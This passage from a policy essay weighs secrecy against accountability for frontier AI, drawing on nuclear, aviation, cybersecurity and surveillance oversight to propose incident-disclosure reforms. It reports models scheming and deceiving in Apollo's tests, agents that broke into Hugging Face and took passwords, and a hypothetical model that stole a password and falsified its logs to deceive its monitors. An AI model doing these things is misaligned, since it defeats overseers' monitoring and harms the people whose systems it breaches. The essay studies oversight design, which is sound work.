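*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, identifies a similar danger even without a government project. A company that uses its best models internally to speed up its research could advance quickly while its public products showed little sign of it. Stix and colleagues propose that companies adopt rules for internal use and share information about it with selected outsiders. The internal-use summaries that California and New York require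 are a modest version of this.

### How secrecy could make AI less safe

Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025. The model schemed and deceived so often in the tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice and said it had largely fixed the problem in the version it released.

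The case supports both sides of the argument. Apollo tested an unreleased model under an agreement with Anthropic, and a secret project could use evaluators in the same way. But the public learned of Apollo's warning because Anthropic chose to publish it. If the model had been classified, an official could have withheld the warning, and other developers could not have checked their own models for the same fault. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's released models and published the results, including unflattering ones. They could test each other's classified models only if the government gave a competitor's staff security clearances.

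Outsiders may find problems that a company has overlooked. Hugging Face reported the July 2026 attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If a model were confined to a government network, there might be no outsiders who could notice a similar incident.

Small groups also make decisions with few objections, because the people who would object don't know there is anything to decide. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had made the terms of surrender public and Japan had refused them. The petition went through official channels and never reached Truman, who might well have rejected it. The government kept it classified until 1961.

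**Employees who leave or leak.** Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after he learned that Germany was no longer trying to build an atomic bomb. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so they could not weigh his reasons.

Hall acted on his doubts by leaking. He later explained that he had feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb. His case suggests that concentrating a powerful technology in one country can itself lead people to leak, including those with clearances. It doesn't show how often this happens, and most of the scientists who had doubts kept the secret. AI researchers can leave for another company more easily than the bomb scientists could. A government that imposed strict secrecy could lose them, along with the many foreign researchers who would struggle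 to get clearances.

Governments that can't see a rival's programme often assume the worst. In the late 1950s American intelligence officials predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led them to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was lower still. By then, partly because of Soviet secrecy, the United States had already begun the large missile build-up that Soviet leaders feared.

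The same thing could happen in AI. If China saw American developers stop publishing, it might conclude, as Flyorov did, that they had found something important. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a government in that position might even sabotage data centres. But secrecy can also hide weakness, and a country that is behind may prefer to keep its rivals uncertain. Limited disclosure between governments would deal with this danger better than public disclosure, because a rival would want evidence it could verify.

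### Can cleared overseers take the public's place?

Defenders of secrecy reply that the public does not have to see everything, as long as someone independent does. They argue that members of Congress, inspectors general and cleared scientists could read the full test results, which ordinary readers could not judge anyway.

The nuclear programme had overseers of this kind. In July 1947, three months after Haywood's memo, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) told Congress that it could not describe important parts of its work in a public report, but that it discussed them with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the law authorised to receive information on all the Commission's activities. The plutonium injections still did not come to public attention, and the reports stayed restricted for more than 20 years.

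This is one example, from a time when Congress trusted the agency and wanted more bombs, but it shows a general weakness. Overseers who depend on an agency for information will learn least about the things it most wants to hide, unless they can search its records or hear from its staff without its permission. Cleared oversight is still useful where public disclosure falls short, since a cleared scientist could repeat a dangerous weapons test that the public would see at most in summary. The 1947 record is a reason to give cleared overseers independent access, and not to treat them as a full substitute for public reports.

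The other reply is that open reporting invites theft. The Smyth Report did help the Soviets, who printed about 30,000 copies in Russian, by showing them which methods of making nuclear material had worked. Fuchs and Hall helped them far more by passing on the bomb design itself. The AI disclosure laws require much less technical detail than the Smyth Report contained. The reports would be more useful to a thief if regulators asked how a model got past a particular defence, so that kind of detail belongs in a confidential report.

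Historians cannot fully measure the harms or the benefits of secrecy. They can count the abuses that came to light, but not the abuses that are still secret or the thefts that secrecy prevented.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The government paid for the Manhattan Project and controlled its results, but private companies build frontier AI, sell it to the public and compete for the same engineers. Customers find faults in released models every day, and reporters, investors and state lawyers ask questions that nobody outside the Manhattan Project could have asked in 1945. Complete secrecy would be harder to impose on frontier AI, so most of the harm to safety and accountability described here would come from secrecy about unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

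Private organizations also have motives for a cover-up. The AEC worked largely through universities and companies, which had reputations to protect. In 1947 the University of Rochester's Andrew Dowdy asked Los Alamos for advance notice before it declassified his hospital's part of the plutonium experiment, because he was concerned about bad publicity and wanted to protect one of the doctors from legal trouble. An AI company has the same concerns, and more money at stake. Without a government contract it can keep quiet, but it can't have an employee prosecuted for revealing a national secret. If it works on a classified project, officials might classify its embarrassing results, whether or not anyone intended to hide a failure, and an employee who revealed them could then be prosecuted.

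AI differs from the bomb in two technical ways, one favoring secrecy and the other disclosure. A stolen bomb design was useless without years of work on uranium, whereas someone who steals model weights can use them at once on enough chips. Secrecy about weights may therefore delay others longer than secrecy about the bomb did. But a bomb does nothing until someone uses it, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were already running on OpenAI's computers, against its wishes. Hugging Face needed to know quickly what they had done and which passwords they had taken. Patients whom doctors had injected with plutonium also needed to know what had been done to them, and the AEC could keep them ignorant for decades because they had no way to detect it themselves.

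## Can secrecy and accountability be combined?

Nuclear regulators, air safety officials and the judges who oversee spying all handle information that would be dangerous to publish but that outsiders need to check. They have found several ways to allow those checks while protecting the information, and in 2026 AI companies and the White House began trying some of them. Most of these arrangements have weaknesses, often because the people being checked decide what the outsiders can see.

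### Nuclear plants and a spill in Tennessee

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, requires plant owners to report emergencies and safety problems within one, four or eight hours, depending on severity. It posts new reports on its website every working morning (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2*), and in December 2024 it did so on 21 days (NRC, *Event Notification Reports for 2024*). The public can therefore usually read about a fault within days, whereas an AI incident reported to California would appear, at most, in an anonymised yearly total.

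Congress requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to report each year on its security inspections "in classified form and unclassified form", according to NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* (2023). The commission carried out 184 of these inspections in 2023, and NRC (2024) announced that anyone could read the unclassified report.

This system failed in Tennessee, where the NRC took 13 months to tell Congress and the public about a uranium leak. On 6 March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked onto the floor of the Nuclear Fuel Services plant in Erwin. The liquid could have started a nuclear chain reaction, which would probably have given at least one worker enough radiation to cause acute illness or death. Barton (2007), the senior Republican on the House energy committee, complained about the delay in a letter he wrote with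 a colleague.

The delay came from an August 2004 policy. The Energy Department's naval reactors office had warned that someone who collected enough of the NRC's public documents could weaken the plant's security. The commission responded by marking all correspondence about two fuel companies' naval work "Official Use Only" and removing 1,740 documents from its public archive. It also sealed the papers about the policy, according to CBS News.

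The spill closed the plant for seven months. In February 2007 the commission changed the plant's licence and gave the public 20 days to request a hearing. Nobody did, because the commission had stamped that notice "Official Use Only" too, according to Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007), which summarises a New York Times report.

The spill became public because the NRC mentioned it briefly in a yearly report to Congress, and the Associated Press followed it up. Barton accepted that the NRC should withhold security details but objected to a label that covered everything. In July the NRC released the licence order and a redacted transcript of a closed meeting (NRC, 2007). It reversed the policy in September, according to *Nuclear agency release thousands secret documents* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2007).

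The naval office had a sound reason to hide some documents, but the NRC's response also hid an accident. A broad secrecy clause in an AI developer's defence contract could also conceal accidents. A regulator can also cut back its own reporting requirements. The NRC has proposed dropping some non-emergency notifications and expected the change to take effect in 2026. NRC analysts calculated that the savings would outweigh the costs to local governments that still wanted the information.

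### Protected reports in aviation and cybersecurity

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. The system works in four steps:

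1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report of an unsafe event.
2. NASA's analysts read it and warn the FAA or the industry about urgent hazards.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that identifies the sender.
4. NASA adds many of the anonymised reports to a public database.

A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports, but they can't show how often a problem happens, because reporting is voluntary and NASA does not verify most reports.

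AI staff could use a similar service to report near misses, such as a model that tried to alter its logs and failed. Their reports would be harder to keep anonymous than those of pilots, thousands of whom fly the same aircraft. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual failure might identify both the company and the engineer.

Congress chose to make reporting of major cyberattacks compulsory but to protect the reports. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, to report major incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The public can't obtain the reports under freedom of information laws, and plaintiffs can't use them in court. Unlike classification, which restricts the facts themselves, these protections cover only the report,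 so investigators can still get the same facts from other sources.

CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and estimated that they would cover about 316,000 organisations. It then postponed the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. Nobody has to report until a final rule takes effect, so there is little evidence of how well the protections work.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a more public approach in a 2023 rule for listed companies. A company must tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. The US Attorney General can delay the announcement for 30 days if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, then for another 30 days, and in extraordinary circumstances for a further 60. After that, the company needs the SEC's permission to stay silent. The rule's weakness is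 that the company itself decides whether an attack is material.

### Cleared outsiders

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the government's requests to spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States. It meets in secret and normally hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has had to keep a list of at least five outside experts who can obtain security clearances. It must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate.

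These experts can change the outcome of a case. In 2018 they argued that the FBI kept inadequate records of its searches for Americans in a database of intercepted communications. The court agreed, and an appeals court upheld that part of the ruling in 2019. The government published redacted versions of the decisions that October.

Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decide when a case needs an outside expert, and they did not appoint one when the FBI applied to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the bureau's four applications. He was able to find them because he could read the classified case files and interview agents, and he published most of his findings.

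Inspectors general are less independent than that case suggests. The Secretary of Defense can stop some of his inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, although Congress must be told within 30 days. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

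### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whom Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four commitments:

1. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems.
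2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor will assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the process and receive reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary, and the signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. They did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring's lawyers think could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A statute that set the standards would reduce the antitrust risk.

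None of the four commitments requires a company to tell the public or a regulator about an incident. If a model evaded its controls during defence work, the company's directors should hear about it, but perhaps nobody else would.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two AI companies have pledged to go further with outside evaluation than the accord requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

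METR was the first outside evaluator to get employee-level access at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

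Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

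On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this.

Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo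 can say so.

Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the projects are short, that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones the public knows least about.

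Staff may also be afraid to help outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said former colleagues feared that the company would search their personal phones.

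Outside evaluators have found faults that the companies missed. In 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. But evaluators can create a security risk, because a spy could target them instead of the developer. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, though METR says the key was for public models and believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

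NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes researchers who say that safety test results often reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test. An evaluator with full access could therefore still miss a danger, but could at least examine an incident afterwards.

### A classified channel between companies and the government

The disputes over embedded evaluators have mostly concerned trade secrets, while Hersman deals with classified information. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body where government and company staff with security clearances would share intelligence about people trying to misuse AI, especially to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies would report suspicious activity by their users, and the government would tell them which threats were real so that they could design better tests and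 safeguards.

She argues that existing bodies lack the legal authority, the classified computer systems and the cleared staff to do this. The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports part of her case, because officials and the company had no settled process for examining the evidence together. The centre could start under a national security memorandum that Trump issued that month, which told agencies to build partnerships with AI companies.

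The centre would make the government better informed, but the partnership she describes does not include state regulators or the public. Its staff would also depend on the companies' cooperation, which could make them slow to criticise a partner. The centre would therefore help more with threats from outsiders than with a developer's own failures.

### Six options for an incident in defence work

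Each of these models suggests a change to the AI disclosure laws. The table shows how six possible changes would apply to the hypothetical incident of March 2027, in which an AI model working on the Defense Department's supply software took a password and falsified its logs.

| Option | What it would change | What it would leave unsolved | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice with a classified annex | The public would learn soon afterwards that a model had deceived its developer | The notice could expose a secret project | State legislatures, and Congress for classified work |
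| Redactions that lapse | Readers would eventually see passages the developer had cut | Classified facts | State legislatures, or New York's regulator |
| Independent check on redactions | Someone other than the developer would judge its reasons | Classified passages, unless the checker has a clearance | State legislatures |
| Cleared state officials or auditors | A few people outside the federal government could read the full account | They could not repeat it or easily use it in court | Federal agencies, and Congress to guarantee access |
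| Protected route to Congress | The engineer could report with less risk to her career | The public and the states might still learn nothing | Congress |
| Enforcing the ban on classifying embarrassments | Officials would have to defend their reasons for secrecy | The process could take months | Congress or the president |

A public notice could be short. It might name the developer and report that a model in internal use had deceived its monitors in early March, that no one was injured, and that the company had stopped it. The state would hold the fuller report, and any classified facts would go into an annex for readers with security clearances. The Defense Department could approve standard wording when it signed the contract, so the company would not have to wait ten business days for permission to release each notice.

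For unclassified work, the states could do this themselves by amending their confidentiality rules. California would also have to narrow its exception for federal contracts so that a contract could never block the notice. For classified work, Congress would have to require the department to approve a notice by a deadline. Any such law should let officials withhold the annex but not the notice, because in Tennessee the NRC hid both. If the notice itself would expose a secret project, the law could compromise as the SEC does, by allowing a short delay that ends unless a senior official renews it.

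Some groups want more reporting. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for mandatory AI incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues. In September, a coalition told the White House in a letter that Congress needs full access to the secret testing framework as it writes rules for frontier AI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

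California and New York let developers keep redacted passages secret indefinitely and discard the unredacted originals after five years. The states could instead require developers to restore each passage after a year unless they justified the cut again. For example, a developer might redact the part of its safety framework that explains how a model obtained a password. Once the company had closed the security gap, it would have little reason to keep the passage secret.

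A U.S. state can't shorten the time that information stays classified. Under Executive Order 13526, officials normally classify information for up to ten years, or up to 25 if its sensitivity requires it. A state rule that ended secrecy after a set time would therefore help most with trade secrets and with passages that a company had labelled "national security" but no official had classified.

A state could routinely have an evaluator read every passage a developer redacts and publish an opinion on whether the reason for the cut was valid. Anthropic allowed a similar check in March 2026, when it gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the redactions as well as the evidence. Illinois could adopt this check most easily, because its auditors will already be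 able to read the originals. The developer should not be the only one to choose the evaluator. Even an unclassified contract might require the department's permission before the evaluator could see the logs.

State officials with security clearances could read material that the evaluator could not. The federal programme for state clearances lets a governor see classified information without a background investigation. Other state officials usually receive a Secret clearance, so they could not read about the incident if the department classified it as Top Secret. Officials with access could press the department to act, but a lawsuit based on what they had read might fail because of the state secrets privilege. Congress could make their access more reliable by declaring that a state regulator has a need to know about any critical safety incident at a company it regulates.

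It could also create a panel of cleared AI specialists, similar to the surveillance court's outside experts. In the March incident, a specialist could argue that the model's general tendency to deceive was not a military secret and that other developers needed to know about it. The panel would work best if judges or Congress chose its members and if they could take up a case without being invited.

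The engineer is already protected if she takes her concern to Congress, but for the same protection, an engineer on an intelligence contract would need the change to the contractor statutes that the Senate has passed. POGO also wants federal whistleblowers to be able to take retaliation claims directly to court. Either change would make reporting safer, but Congress would still not have to act.

Executive Order 13526 bans classifying information to hide embarrassment. It also lets anyone with authorised access challenge a classification, and agencies must protect challengers from retribution. The agency has 60 days to give a first written response. If it has not answered within 120 days, the challenger can go to a panel of officials from several agencies. An engineer who challenged the secrecy of the incident on 3 March 2027 could wait until July to reach the panel, whereas New York requires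 incident reports within 72 hours.

The panel can be effective. In its first two decades it released more information from roughly three-quarters of the documents it reviewed on appeal, although most of these were older records that members of the public had requested. But it belongs to the executive branch, and a president could rewrite the order. Congress could put the ban into a statute. It could also require an inspector general to rule within days on challenges about safety incidents, and to tell the intelligence or armed services committees whenever an agency disagreed.
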